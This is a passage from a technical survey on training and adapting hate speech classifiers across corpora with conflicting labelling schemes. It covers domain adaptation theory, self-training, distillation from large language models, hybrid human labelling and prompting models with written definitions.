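This conversion can't be reversed. A text with 54% contentment and 46% sadness has a valence of about zero, the same as a text with no feeling. The paper also gives both emotions values for arousal and for dominance, the sense of being in control. Averaging these in the same way gives −0.08 for arousal and 0.00 for dominance, so even three numbers barely distinguish the bittersweet text from the neutral one.

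Fixed values also make every sad text equally negative. Buechel and Hahn (2017), in *A Flexible Mapping Scheme for Discrete and Dimensional Emotion Representations*, learn the conversion from items that people have rated in both formats. For a new word with ratings for joy, anger and the other categories, their method finds the words with the most similar ratings and averages their valence. If it averages two words with valences of 2.0 and 2.6, the new word gets 2.3. They report that the method is about as reliable as human ratings, and their follow-up, *Emotion Representation Mapping for Automatic Lexicon Construction (Mostly) Performs on Human Level* (2018), reaches a similar conclusion.

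Buechel and Hahn's 2023 model converts between many label formats through one shared representation, much as multi-task training shares an encoder. It covers words, texts and facial images in sixteen datasets, and they found no loss in prediction quality.

These methods work because the formats all describe the emotion in a word or text. The clinical labels from Landi and colleagues instead describe whether a text passes judgement on the patient. "The patient was tearful after her mother's death" conveys sadness but doesn't judge the patient, so an annotator following their instructions would label it neutral. Converting an emotion corpus to valence would therefore not produce training data for the clinical task, even though both use the word "valence".

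### Training from the names of the classes

In *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets*, Jin, Wanner and colleagues (2023) used X-Class, a weakly supervised method that needs only unlabelled texts and the names of the classes.

X-Class represents each word by the average of its BERT vectors across the corpus. It starts each class with its name, such as "women", and adds the most similar words one at a time, giving the j-th word a weight of 1/j. If a class has three words, its name gets 55% of the total weight and the other two get 27% and 18%. X-Class then represents each text by a weighted average of its words, giving more weight to words that resemble a class, and groups the texts into clusters that start from the class representations. It trains a classifier on the texts it assigned most confidently. Jin and colleagues added a check that keeps a text only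 if its cluster and its nearest class representation indicate the same class.

They tested the method on the Waseem corpus, with the classes "sexist" and "racist", and on SBIC, a corpus of social media posts, with six target groups. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Training | Tested on Waseem | Tested on SBIC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels from the same corpus | 0.980 | 0.946 |
| BERT, labels from the other corpus | 0.932 | not possible |
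| X-Class, unlabelled texts from the same corpus | 0.962 | 0.766 |
| X-Class, unlabelled texts from the other corpus | 0.916 | 0.583 |

On Waseem, X-Class with unlabelled target texts beat BERT trained on SBIC labels by 3 points. BERT could not transfer from Waseem to SBIC, because no mapping can divide "racist" into "Black", "Jewish", "Muslim" and "Asian". X-Class could, but it did badly on the "Asian" and "LGBT" classes. The word "Asian" occurs only four times in the Waseem training texts, always before "women" or "girls", so X-Class learned unrelated keywords for that class.

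Jin and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of the class definitions and the texts. When they kept the Waseem training texts but took the class representations from SBIC, accuracy on SBIC rose from 69.8% to 75.1%. Using SBIC's texts as well raised it to 81.4%. They attribute the first gain to the definitions and the second to the texts, which would make the two about equally important.

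Judged by macro-F1, however, the texts would account for the whole gain, because the score fell by half a point in the first step and rose by 19 points in the second. The "definition" is also a list of keywords that X-Class learned from the texts, not a rule that annotators followed. The experiment therefore shows that better keywords can raise accuracy, but it can't measure the effect of changing the labelling rules.

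X-Class also has a narrower use than the other methods. Every text in these experiments was already known to be hateful, so X-Class only had to identify the type of hate or its target. Another classifier would still be needed to decide whether a text is hateful at all, which is the step where labelling schemes conflict most.

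## Adapting a classifier to the target corpus

A developer who has merged every available corpus may still have no labels from the target corpus. Unlabelled target texts are usually easy to collect, so many methods adapt a classifier with those alone, and others add a few hundred human labels. A developer can learn from unlabelled texts which words and topics are new, but not that the target's annotators follow a different rule.

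### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, expressed this limit as a bound. If ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of a classifier h on the source and target corpora, then, apart from a term for sampling error,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the texts in the two corpora differ. Any two classifiers disagree on some share of the texts in each corpus, and ½ d(S, T) is the largest difference between the two shares for any pair of classifiers of the type in use. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of that type achieves.

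To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On a target text, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d(S, T) higher on the target than on the source, and on the source it is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these terms gives the bound.

A researcher can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. Estimating λ requires labelled target texts, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of them would not need to adapt a source classifier. They ignored λ in their experiments on Amazon reviews because praise for a book and praise for a deep fryer share many words, so one good classifier probably exists for both. That assumption is doubtful for corpora that define hate differently.

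Suppose two corpora contain the same kinds of text, and 30% of the texts in each are insults that attack no group. The source annotators call these insults hate and the target annotators don't. The divergence between the corpora is zero, but any classifier gets each insult wrong in one of them, so λ is at least 0.30. A classifier with no errors on the source is wrong on 30% of the target, and unlabelled target text can't reveal those errors.

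### When alignment raises the error

Many adaptation methods try to shrink the divergence by representing source and target texts in the same way. This does not lower λ, and *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that it can raise λ.

Their example uses numbers instead of texts. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have the label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ have the label 1. A classifier that outputs 1 for everything between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes, so λ is 0. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the two sets perfectly, since both are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. But inputs above ½ now have the label 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and inputs below ½ have the reverse. Any output is therefore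 wrong in exactly one corpus, so λ is 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source misclassifies every target example.

A text classifier could likewise treat insults as hate in short posts with hashtags and as harmless in long forum comments, and so fit two conflicting labelling schemes. Alignment removes the cues, here length and hashtags, that the classifier would need to do this.

Unequal shares of positive examples also limit accuracy after alignment. If the alignment is perfect, a classifier flags the same share of texts in both corpora. When 83% of source texts and 27% of target texts are positive, its error rates on the two corpora must therefore add up to at least 56 percentage points. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a general version of this result, in which the minimum combined error rises as the alignment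 improves.

### Three methods that use unlabelled text

Tests on abusive language largely agree with the theory. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over six transfers among three corpora. The top two rows come from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Cross-corpora Abusive Language Detection* (Bose, Illina and Fohr, 2021), which used Davidson, Waseem and HatEval. The others come from *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection* (Bose, Aletras and colleagues, 2022), which replaced Davidson with Vidgen, a corpus that people built with a classifier over several rounds.

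| Method | Mean without it | Mean with it | Worst transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 0.612 | 0.629 | Waseem to HatEval, 0.578 to 0.565 |
| Adversarial alignment | 0.612 | 0.498 | Davidson to Waseem, 0.675 to 0.415 |
| Penalty on source-specific words | 0.581 | 0.605 | none fell |
| Penalty on group names | 0.581 | 0.572 | HatEval to Waseem, 0.700 to 0.641 |

Continued pretraining hides some words in the target texts and trains the language model to fill them in, before the usual fine-tuning on source labels. This exposes the model to the target's vocabulary but not to its labels. About two-thirds of the average gain came from the Waseem-to-Davidson transfer alone, where the score rose by 7 points. Mixing source texts into the pretraining cancelled the gain. General web text seems to help less, at least in English. Dang and colleagues continued BERT's pretraining on 1.5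 million English web texts and gained 0.3 points, although their classifiers also had labelled examples from the test corpora, which left less room for improvement.

Adversarial alignment trains two networks against each other. One predicts which corpus a text came from using the encoder's output, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. The method in the table scored 0.415 on Waseem, about the same as a program that flags nothing. A second adversarial method averaged 0.514. For both, the two largest losses were between Davidson and Waseem, whose positive shares are 83% and 27%, as in the calculation above. Bose and colleagues also attribute the losses to the alignment ignoring classes, which can place harmless target texts beside abusive source texts.

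Part of the gap arises because the baseline started from HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on abusive Reddit comments, and the adversarial methods did not. But in the 2022 comparison, where the baseline was ordinary BERT with continued pretraining, the same two methods still scored 3 to 4 points lower on average. Their one clear success there was a gain of almost 10 points when adapting from Waseem to Vidgen.

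Penalties on shortcut words are more selective. A simple classifier first learns to tell source texts from target texts, which yields a list of words typical of the source. The method then measures how much each word contributes to the hate classifier's decisions and keeps the words that are on the list and also influential. During the next pass through the training data, it adds a penalty to the loss:

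L = L_class + c · Σ φ(t)²,

where φ(t) is the contribution of word t and c sets the strength of the penalty. With Waseem as the source, the list included "football", "sports" and "commentary", much the same words that Wiegand and colleagues had found by hand.

Penalising a fixed list of group names is riskier. Nearly all the remaining abusive tweets in Waseem are sexist, so a word like "women" is probably a useful cue there. Penalising group names lowered the score by 6 points on the transfer from HatEval to Waseem. Another way of penalising them raised the overall average to 0.599, but most of that gain came from one transfer.

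*Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (2022), by the same researchers, tried finding the shortcuts from a classifier's errors on labelled target texts. Combined with continued pretraining, this averaged 0.608, hardly better than the 0.605 from unlabelled text. However, both results depend on target labels, because both papers used about 1,000 labelled target texts to choose settings. A penalty can also only stop a classifier from relying on "football", not teach it that the target's annotators accept insults between individuals.

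### Labels from the classifier itself

In self-training, the developer labels the target texts with the source classifier and keeps the labels with the highest confidence. The developer then fine-tunes the classifier on these pseudo-labels and repeats the process.

The classifier's mistakes then become training data. Suppose a classifier trained on the Waseem dataset is run on 100 harmless tweets about football from the target corpus and, like the one Wiegand and colleagues tested, flags 70 of them as hate. If it is confident about those 70, they enter the training set as hate, and "football" becomes a stronger cue. In the next round the classifier may flag 85. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection in images, describes the same loop and notes that nothing in the loop corrects the errors. Schröder and Heyer (2024), in *Self-Training for Sample-Efficient Active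 Learning*, warn that self-training can also spread a bias towards particular classes.

Shubeli and colleagues tested self-training on the six transfers among Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain. They used BERT to label the target texts, kept those with a predicted probability of at least 0.85 for either class, and trained BERT on them for up to six rounds. Mean AUC fell from 0.672 to 0.647. AUC fell on three transfers and rose on one, from Davidson to HateXplain. It did not change on the two transfers from HatEval, because no text reached the 0.85 threshold.

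Training on labels that several classifiers agree on helps only a little. In tri-training, three copies of BERT learn from different samples of the source corpus, and each then trains on target texts to which the other two give the same label. Tri-training reached 0.703, compared with 0.688 for averaging three source classifiers. All three copies learn from the same corpus, so they tend to learn the same shortcuts.

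### Labels from a language model

A large language model that has not been fine-tuned on the source corpus is less likely to have learned that corpus's shortcuts. Shubeli and colleagues used Llama-3 8B as a teacher for BERT, which takes much less compute to run on every post. They asked Llama ten differently worded questions about each text, with two labelled example posts in every prompt, and averaged the probabilities it gave to "hate".

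In distillation, they kept the texts on which Llama's average score was at least 0.85 for either class and fine-tuned the source-trained BERT once on Llama's labels. They also tried a compromise in which BERT supplied the labels but trained only on texts where Llama's scores were close to BERT's.

| What BERT learned from the target | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.672 |
| Its own confident labels | 0.647 |
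| Unlabelled text, by continued pretraining | 0.711 |
| Its own labels where Llama agreed | 0.778 |
| Llama's confident labels | 0.861 |
| (Llama's own scores, without BERT) | 0.874 |

Distillation recovered most of Llama's advantage, and on Davidson the distilled BERT outperformed Llama by 2 points. But pseudo-labels also reproduce the teacher's definition of hate. Llama's confident labels differed from the human labels for 7.3% of texts in Davidson, 24.2% in HatEval and 35.2% in HateXplain. On HateXplain, 99% of these errors were false positives. The prompts probably contributed, since all ten questions use the word "offensive" and most also cover offensive posts that attack no group. That suits Davidson, where the "hate" class in this experiment consists mostly of offensive tweets, much better than HateXplain.

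An AUC can hide this problem. If 41% of the confident HateXplain texts are hateful, as in the test set, then Llama labelled about three-quarters of the confident texts as hate, and nearly half of those labels were wrong. BERT, trained on these labels, still ranked the posts fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.85, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 it would probably flag far too many.

Dang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added about 46,000 web texts, labelled by the language model Qwen2.5-14B, to training data from seven human-labelled corpora. BERT's macro-F1 on Davidson's tweets rose from 0.49 to 0.78. On the other six English test sets it changed by between −4 and +1.5 points, and the German average fell by 3.5 points. One explanation is that Qwen counted offensive language as hate, as the researchers did when they merged the labels on Davidson's tweets.

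### Adding human labels

Shubeli and colleagues then combined the two kinds of label in a hybrid method, which trains BERT on pseudo-labels and on human labels added in batches of 200. If a text has both, the human label replaces the pseudo-label. After each batch, training restarts from the source-trained version of BERT, so the model does not build on labels that have since changed.

| Human labels | Human labels only | With Llama's labels, random choice | Best hybrid for each transfer |
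|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 | 0.869 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 | 0.894 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 | 0.914 |

Llama's labels add 10 points with 200 human labels and less than 1 point with 2,000. A developer with thousands of human labels therefore gains little, on average, from a teacher model.

A stricter baseline is the best option that needs no human labels, which was either Llama itself or the distilled BERT. A hybrid needed 200 to 800 human labels to outperform it, depending mainly on the target.

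| Target | Best AUC without human labels | Human labels needed to beat it | Gain at 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.97 | 200 | 0.5 points |
| HatEval | 0.80 | 400 to 600 | 7 points |
| HateXplain | 0.88 | 800 | 2 to 3 points |

In some of these cases the hybrid wins by a tiny margin. If it has to win by at least 0.001, the upper figure rises from 800 to 1,000. Human labels alone overtook the best label-free option only on HatEval, after 600 labels in one transfer and 1,000 in the other.

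AUC improved more on HatEval than on HateXplain, even though Llama made fewer errors on HatEval. One likely reason is that nearly all of Llama's errors on HateXplain are false positives. Flagging too many posts leaves their ranking largely intact, so AUC has less room to improve.

The researchers also compared three methods of choosing which texts people should label: at random, by BERT's or Llama's uncertainty, or by disagreement between the two models. With 200 labels, mean AUC differed by less than 0.01 between methods, and with 2,000 it ranged from 0.899 to 0.906. Choosing texts by disagreement found more of Llama's mistakes. About 40% of the chosen texts had a wrong Llama label, compared with 26% of random ones. But many of those texts had fallen below the confidence threshold and were already excluded from the training set.

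Results on some targets differed from the averages. With 2,000 labels, choosing texts by disagreement beat random choice by about 3 points on HatEval but trailed it by 2 points when transferring from Davidson to HateXplain. On HateXplain, choosing the texts that Llama was unsure about beat the label-free option after 800 labels, while random choice needed 1,200 or 1,600. On all six transfers, no other rule beat the label-free option with fewer labels than this one, so it is a reasonable default with a teacher like Llama.

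### Where the teacher stayed ahead

The hybrid never matched Llama on HatEval's official test set. Llama's AUC was 0.763, while the one hybrid tested there reached 0.657 from Davidson and 0.683 from HateXplain with 2,000 labels. The human labels came from HatEval's training data, where tweets with certain hashtags are hateful much more often than in the official test set. Training BERT on more of these labels may have taught it a rule that doesn't hold in the test set.

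On ToxiGen, a corpus of machine-generated statements about minorities, Llama also scored highest, at 0.915, while no hybrid exceeded 0.868. Adding Llama's labels to 2,000 randomly chosen human labels still raised the score by about 5 points.

The best hybrid's score of 0.914 on the main corpora is optimistic because the researchers picked the best method for each transfer after seeing the test scores. The best single rule reached 0.906.

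The test texts may also have been in Llama's pretraining data, which are not public. To examine this, Shubeli and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data are public. Between 34% and 60% of the test texts from the three main corpora appear in those data. OLMo was not consistently more accurate on these texts, but they differ from the rest in other ways, so memorisation remains possible. On ToxiGen, the researchers removed every text with a match in OLMo's pretraining data. OLMo still scored 0.870, and adding its labels to 2,000 human labels still gave a 5-point gain, so memorised test texts are unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

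Adding labels from a weak teacher model can make a classifier much worse. The smaller OLMo-1B scored 0.357 on ToxiGen, which is worse than guessing, yet its confidence was high on 61% of the texts. The best hybrids combining its labels with 2,000 human labels averaged 0.550, compared with 0.800 for human labels alone.

### Spending 500 labels

A team that runs a discussion forum might have a BERT classifier trained on Davidson's corpus, 10,000 unlabelled posts and enough money for 500 labels. The forum's policy might ban attacks on groups but allow insults between users.

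Training on all 500 labels would leave none for detecting a bad teacher. A safer split is 100 random posts for checking the teacher, 200 for training and 200 random posts for a final test. If the teacher is good, training on the other 300 labels might add only about half a point, since raising the number of randomly chosen labels from 200 to 1,000 in the experiments above improved the hybrid by 1.7 points.

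The team's annotators label the 100 posts used for checking under the team's own guideline, then compare Llama's answers with their labels. Suppose 40 posts are hateful and Llama flags 72, including 39 of the 40. Llama is wrong on 34 posts, about as often as on HateXplain. If 28 of the 33 false positives are insults between users, Llama is using a broader definition than the one in the team's policy. The team should rewrite the question before buying more labels and test the new version on the same posts.

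It should also calculate Llama's AUC on these posts. With 40 hateful posts, an AUC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 0.08. That is small enough to distinguish a teacher like Llama from one like OLMo-1B, which averaged 0.654 on the three main corpora, but too large to choose between two good teachers.

If Llama passes, the team uses it to label the remaining posts outside the test sample and keeps the high-confidence labels. People then label the 200 posts where Llama's confidence is lowest, and the team trains BERT on both sets of labels. If the forum resembles the benchmark corpora, the AUC should be closer to 0.87 than to the 0.77 expected from 200 human labels alone. The team can then use the 100 checking posts to choose a threshold and the 200 test posts to measure precision and recall.

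The hybrid may still be worse than Llama, as it was on HateXplain until it had 800 labels. If the team can afford to run Llama on every post, it should include Llama in the final test. A difference of 2 or 3 points on 200 posts would be too small to show which is better, so the team could choose based on cost.

Hate is usually much rarer on real forums than in these corpora. Dang and colleagues had four language models label about 240,000 web texts, and only 1.3% to 2% were labelled as hate, depending on how the models' answers were combined. At that rate, a random sample of 100 posts would contain one or two hateful ones. The team would then have to draw part of each sample from posts that Llama or BERT scores highly, and reweight the results to estimate precision on ordinary traffic.

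If Llama fails the check even with a better question, the team should drop Llama's labels and train on the 200 training posts plus the 100 checking posts. The source labels can still help. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises α · (target error) + (1 − α) · (source error), and derive the α that gives the tightest bound on target error. With 300 target labels, 9,000 source labels and the constants from their review experiment, α is about 0.09, so each target label should count about three times as much as a source label.

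The same formula gives the number of target labels beyond which the source labels only do harm. In the paper's example this was 3,130, which is the complexity of the classifier, 1,601, divided by the square of ½ d(S, T) + λ. The example ignores λ and sets that sum at 0.715. If conflicting definitions raised the sum to 1, the team should discard the source labels once it had 1,601 labels of its own. These figures are for a simple word-count classifier and would not apply directly to BERT, but with BERT too, the source labels should stop being useful sooner when the two labelling schemes conflict more.

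## Giving a language model the target definition

A classifier trained on target labels has to infer the definition of hate speech from examples. A developer can instead write the definition into a prompt and ask a large language model whether a post meets it. When the policy changes, the developer can edit the prompt rather than relabel thousands of posts. But the model may still apply the definition of hate speech it learned in training rather than the one in the prompt.

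Researchers usually test whether a model follows a definition by comparing its answers with a corpus's existing labels, but this check is imperfect. Suppose a guideline excludes personal insults, but the annotators labelled 100 insults among 1,000 posts as hate. A model that applied the guideline perfectly would be marked wrong on those 100 posts, and a model that ignored it could score higher. A more direct check is to give the model two definitions for the same texts and see whether its answers change on exactly the texts where the definitions conflict.

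### When more detail helps

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (June 2025) breaks 20 definitions of hate speech, two of them written by chatbots, into 14 elements. A base definition covers four of them: communication, a target, malevolent content, and a link to a characteristic the target group shares. The researchers first added fuller descriptions of the communication, the target and the content. They then expanded the best version for each model and corpus with a list of characteristics, possible consequences, exceptions and a note that hate can be implicit.

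Three models released between 2022 and 2024 labelled about 3,900 texts from each of three corpora: HateCheck, Kennedy and colleagues' Measuring Hate Speech corpus, and Dynamic, whose texts people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. The scores are macro-F1.

| Corpus | Model | No definition | Corpus's own definition | Best constructed definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama-3 8B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
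| HateCheck | Mistral 7B | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5 XL | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Dynamic | Llama-3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Dynamic | Mistral 7B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Dynamic | Flan-T5 XL | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama-3 8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Mistral 7B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Flan-T5 XL | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

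The corpus's own definition raised the score in four of nine cases and lowered it in five. The scores in the last column are inflated because the researchers picked the best of many definitions after seeing the scores.

Extra detail in the definition helped most when it specified how to label a particular kind of case. When the definition included a sentence listing exceptions, Mistral's error rate on harmless texts that look hateful fell from 35% to 23%, but its error rate on hateful texts with altered spellings rose from 21% to 29%.

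The phrasing of a definition also affected the score. Llama-3 scored 3.5 points higher with the Measuring Hate Speech definition than with the base definition, although both contain the same elements. This gap is larger than most of the differences between definitions in the table.

### The same texts with and without a definition

A structured decision model takes a text, a question and a list of permitted answers, then chooses one answer and gives a score for each. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested six configurations of such models in October 2026, along with CoPE, a moderation model trained to apply written policies. Each classified the same texts twice, once with only the question and answers, and once with the corpus's definition and descriptions of the labels.

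Across four corpora, this gave 28 comparisons. Macro-F1 rose significantly in eight, fell significantly in eight and showed no clear change in twelve. The effect on individual posts was larger. The definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of a decision model's predictions. It changed Qwen3.5-4B's predictions on 21% of the texts in Dynamic, correcting 7% and making 14% newly wrong. On HateXplain, the same model gained 10 points. Although CoPE was trained to follow policies, its predictions agreed less with the labels on three of the four corpora.

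The models were therefore responding to the definitions. Similarly, the models in MUDD changed their ratings more than people did when the definition changed. Some of the losses may come from annotators who did not follow the written definition closely. HateXplain's exact definition was also unavailable, so Paschalides and colleagues substituted Davidson's. They acknowledge that agreement with labels does not measure adherence to a policy, and their experiment cannot show how many of the outputs newly counted as errors were correct under the definition.

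Two large commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, were also tested, but only with the definition included. Sol still labelled 42% of HateXplain's offensive posts as hate when it had to choose between hate, offensive and normal.

### A platform's own policy

Detailed rules helped more consistently in a September 2026 test on the social network Bluesky. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, divided Bluesky's policy into short label descriptions, the principles behind them, and detailed rules about what each label covers and excludes. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' rules, so they used rules from the service that automates some of its labels. They gave models different combinations of the three parts and tested the models on 4,000 posts, many with images, that the researchers had labelled themselves.

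On 1,000 random posts, the detailed rules raised F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the number of posts flagged. With the complete policy, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60, the open-weight models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 both had 0.52, and GPT-5.6 had 0.41. Gemini scored 0.59 when given examples of earlier decisions instead of the rules, at about three times the cost.

Two features of this test favour detailed rules. The annotators applied Bluesky's label taxonomy, so the prompt and the reference labels came largely from one scheme, whereas in many older corpora crowd workers used their own judgement. Also, only 27 of the random posts broke the rules, so F1 depends heavily on false positives, which exclusions are good at preventing.

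The small number of violations also makes the scores uncertain. Gemini found about 18 of the 27, and the margin of error on its recall is about 18 percentage points. The reported F1 of 0.22 for Bluesky's own system is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The system flagged six of the random posts, and its reported precision of 1.00 implies that all six were violations, which would give an F1 of 0.36.

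Majumdar and colleagues also asked models which parts of the policy supported their decisions on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Gemma 4 never cited about half of the 177 rules. When Gemma and Qwen made different decisions on a post, they tended to cite different rules. This suggests that two models can interpret the same policy differently, although a cited rule is not necessarily the reason for a decision.

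### Ten questions and a decision tree

In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) ask a language model ten narrow questions about a text instead of asking for the final label. A decision tree learns from labelled texts how to combine the answers. The table applies the questions to an invented post, "Those immigrants are rats, and they brought crime to our town."

| Question | Answer |
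|---|---|
| 1. Does it target people for a protected characteristic? | yes |
| 2. Is it derogatory or hostile towards them? | yes |
| 3. Does it use a slur? | no |
| 4. Does it dehumanise or vilify them? | yes |
| 5. Does it blame them for society's problems? | yes |
| 6. Does it call for discrimination or exclusion? | no |
| 7. Does it threaten or wish them harm? | no |
| 8. Does it encourage or endorse violence? | no |
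| 9. Does the writer endorse the message, rather than quote or mock it? | yes |
| 10. Would a reasonable member of the group feel attacked? | yes |

Each question goes to the model in a separate prompt so that one answer can't influence another. The prompt includes a short explanation and a few examples. The model writes a brief justification, then answers yes or no. If it refuses or gives an unclear answer, the program compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's next word and uses the more likely one.

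The post becomes the list 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, one of 1,024 possible combinations. The tree splits the training texts by the answers that best separate their labels, and every final group must contain at least 1% of the training data. If a corpus uses a broad definition, answering yes to questions 1 and 2 might be enough for a positive label, while under a narrower definition the tree might also require a threat or a call for exclusion. A developer with a new labelling scheme can keep the answers and refit only the tree, which takes almost no time.

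The next table gives ROC AUC for the checklist with Mistral 24B, for the same model fine-tuned directly, and for fine-tuned BERT. "Other" is the average over four corpora that the classifier was not trained on.

| Training corpus | Checklist, same | Checklist, other | Mistral, same | Mistral, other | BERT, same | BERT, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.869 | 0.742 |
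| HateXplain | 0.830 | 0.901 | 0.924 | 0.658 | 0.866 | 0.688 |
| Stormfront | 0.934 | 0.863 | 0.934 | 0.809 | 0.845 | 0.665 |

On other corpora, the checklist beat BERT by 16 to 21 points. Its advantage over fine-tuning the same large model is less clear. Girón and colleagues tested eight language models with each of the three training corpora, and the checklist had a higher average on other corpora than fine-tuning in only 8 of the 24 cases. None of those 8 cases used Measuring Hate Speech for training. The 0.658 for fine-tuned Mistral is also unusually low. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.864 when fine-tuned on the same corpus and 0.883 with the checklist.

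The paper's claim of greater robustness relies mainly on a different measure, the cross-corpus AUC as a percentage of the in-corpus AUC. A lower in-corpus AUC raises this ratio. With Gemma 3 27B trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the checklist averages 104% and fine-tuning 99%, although fine-tuning has the higher AUC on other corpora (0.889 against 0.870).

In 37 of 40 comparisons, the checklist also beat asking the model directly whether a text was hate speech. On HateXplain, it raised Mistral 24B's AUC from 0.625 to 0.802. But the direct prompt had no examples and no tree trained on hate speech labels, so the gain does not come from the questions alone.

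Paschalides and colleagues tried a similar decomposition without fitting anything to labels. For most corpora, they asked the model whether a text targeted a group and whether it was abusive, and counted it as hate only if both answers were yes. On the three corpora other than HateCheck, this raised macro-F1 significantly in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. Neither GPT model improved significantly. On HateCheck, the Decider model's recall fell from 0.76 to 0.17. Unlike a fixed rule, a fitted tree could learn to ignore a question that a model often answers wrongly, but no experiment here compares the two on the same answers.

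The checklist's questions concern attacks on protected groups, so a decision tree built on them would struggle to separate "you suck" from a neutral remark, a distinction that Davidson's "offensive" label requires.

The method is also slow. On one graphics processor, ten answers took 1.2 seconds per text with Mistral 24B and 2.7 seconds with Gemma 3 27B. Girón and colleagues point out that answering the questions for a whole training corpus takes no longer than fine-tuning a model of that size. But every later post also needs ten answers, so a million posts would take Mistral about two weeks, whereas a fine-tuned classifier processes each post only once.

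### Question order and batching

The layout of the prompt changes the labels even when the definition is fixed. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label 3,000 of Davidson's tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The models included GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. The researchers tested 12 prompt designs, running each three times. The designs varied in which of three ways they asked the questions, whether they presented tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether they asked for the model's confidence.

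The table shows the average effect of each choice on the share of tweets labelled positive, in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions together, offensive first | +2.7 | +2.3 |
| Both questions together, hate first | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| Request for a confidence score | +2.3 | −1.0 |
| Six tweets in one prompt | −5.9 | +1.8 |

These averages don't show how much the models differed. Batching raised the share of tweets labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. Across all combinations of model and design, the share ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% for the same tweets.

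A model can answer a prompt consistently and still disagree with human annotators, so a developer who checks only for consistency could easily miss the disagreement. The median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs of one prompt design, 0.76 between designs, and 0.54 between a model and the human majority. The models' stated confidence doesn't solve the problem, because it matched how well their answers agreed with each other much better than how well they agreed with people.

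Human annotators are sensitive to layout too, as Kern and colleagues found with the same tweets. Reiter and colleagues found that the share of positive labels varied more across designs for models than for people, 1.4 times as much for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. These ratios are approximate because the designs were not identical. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6 points but raised the models' share by about 3, so a pilot with human annotators can't show which layout will suit a model.

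Anyone comparing two definitions should keep the rest of the prompt the same, and ideally repeat the comparison in a second layout, because a gain of 2 or 3 points in one layout could disappear in another.

### Training a model to follow many schemes

Instruction tuning trains a language model on many tasks written as requests and answers, in the hope that it will handle new requests. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) applied it to 36 English datasets of harmful text. They converted about 650,000 examples into prompts such as "Should the text be classified as hateful?" and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on them. They kept the original labels, unlike the researchers who merged corpora into two classes.

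They tested the model on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. They also trained nine other versions, each without one of the test datasets. The scores are mostly macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on the other datasets | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on the test dataset alone | 68.0 |
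| Qwen3-4B, trained on all datasets | 70.3 |

Full training raised the average by 20 points, but training without the test dataset's own examples raised it by only 6. On six of the 17 tasks, the model trained without those examples did worse than the untrained model. Three of those six tasks involve deciding whether a text is aimed at a target. Edman and colleagues suspect that the three datasets followed different guidelines or collection methods, since about 51% of the examples in one are targeted, compared with 85% and 88% in the other two.

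The prompts contain category names but no definitions, because many datasets don't provide definitions. If "hateful" means different things in two datasets, the model can only infer from the text which meaning applies. Instruction tuning with each dataset's definition in the prompt might teach the model to use the definition, but this experiment did not test that.

### Guard models with fixed or written policies

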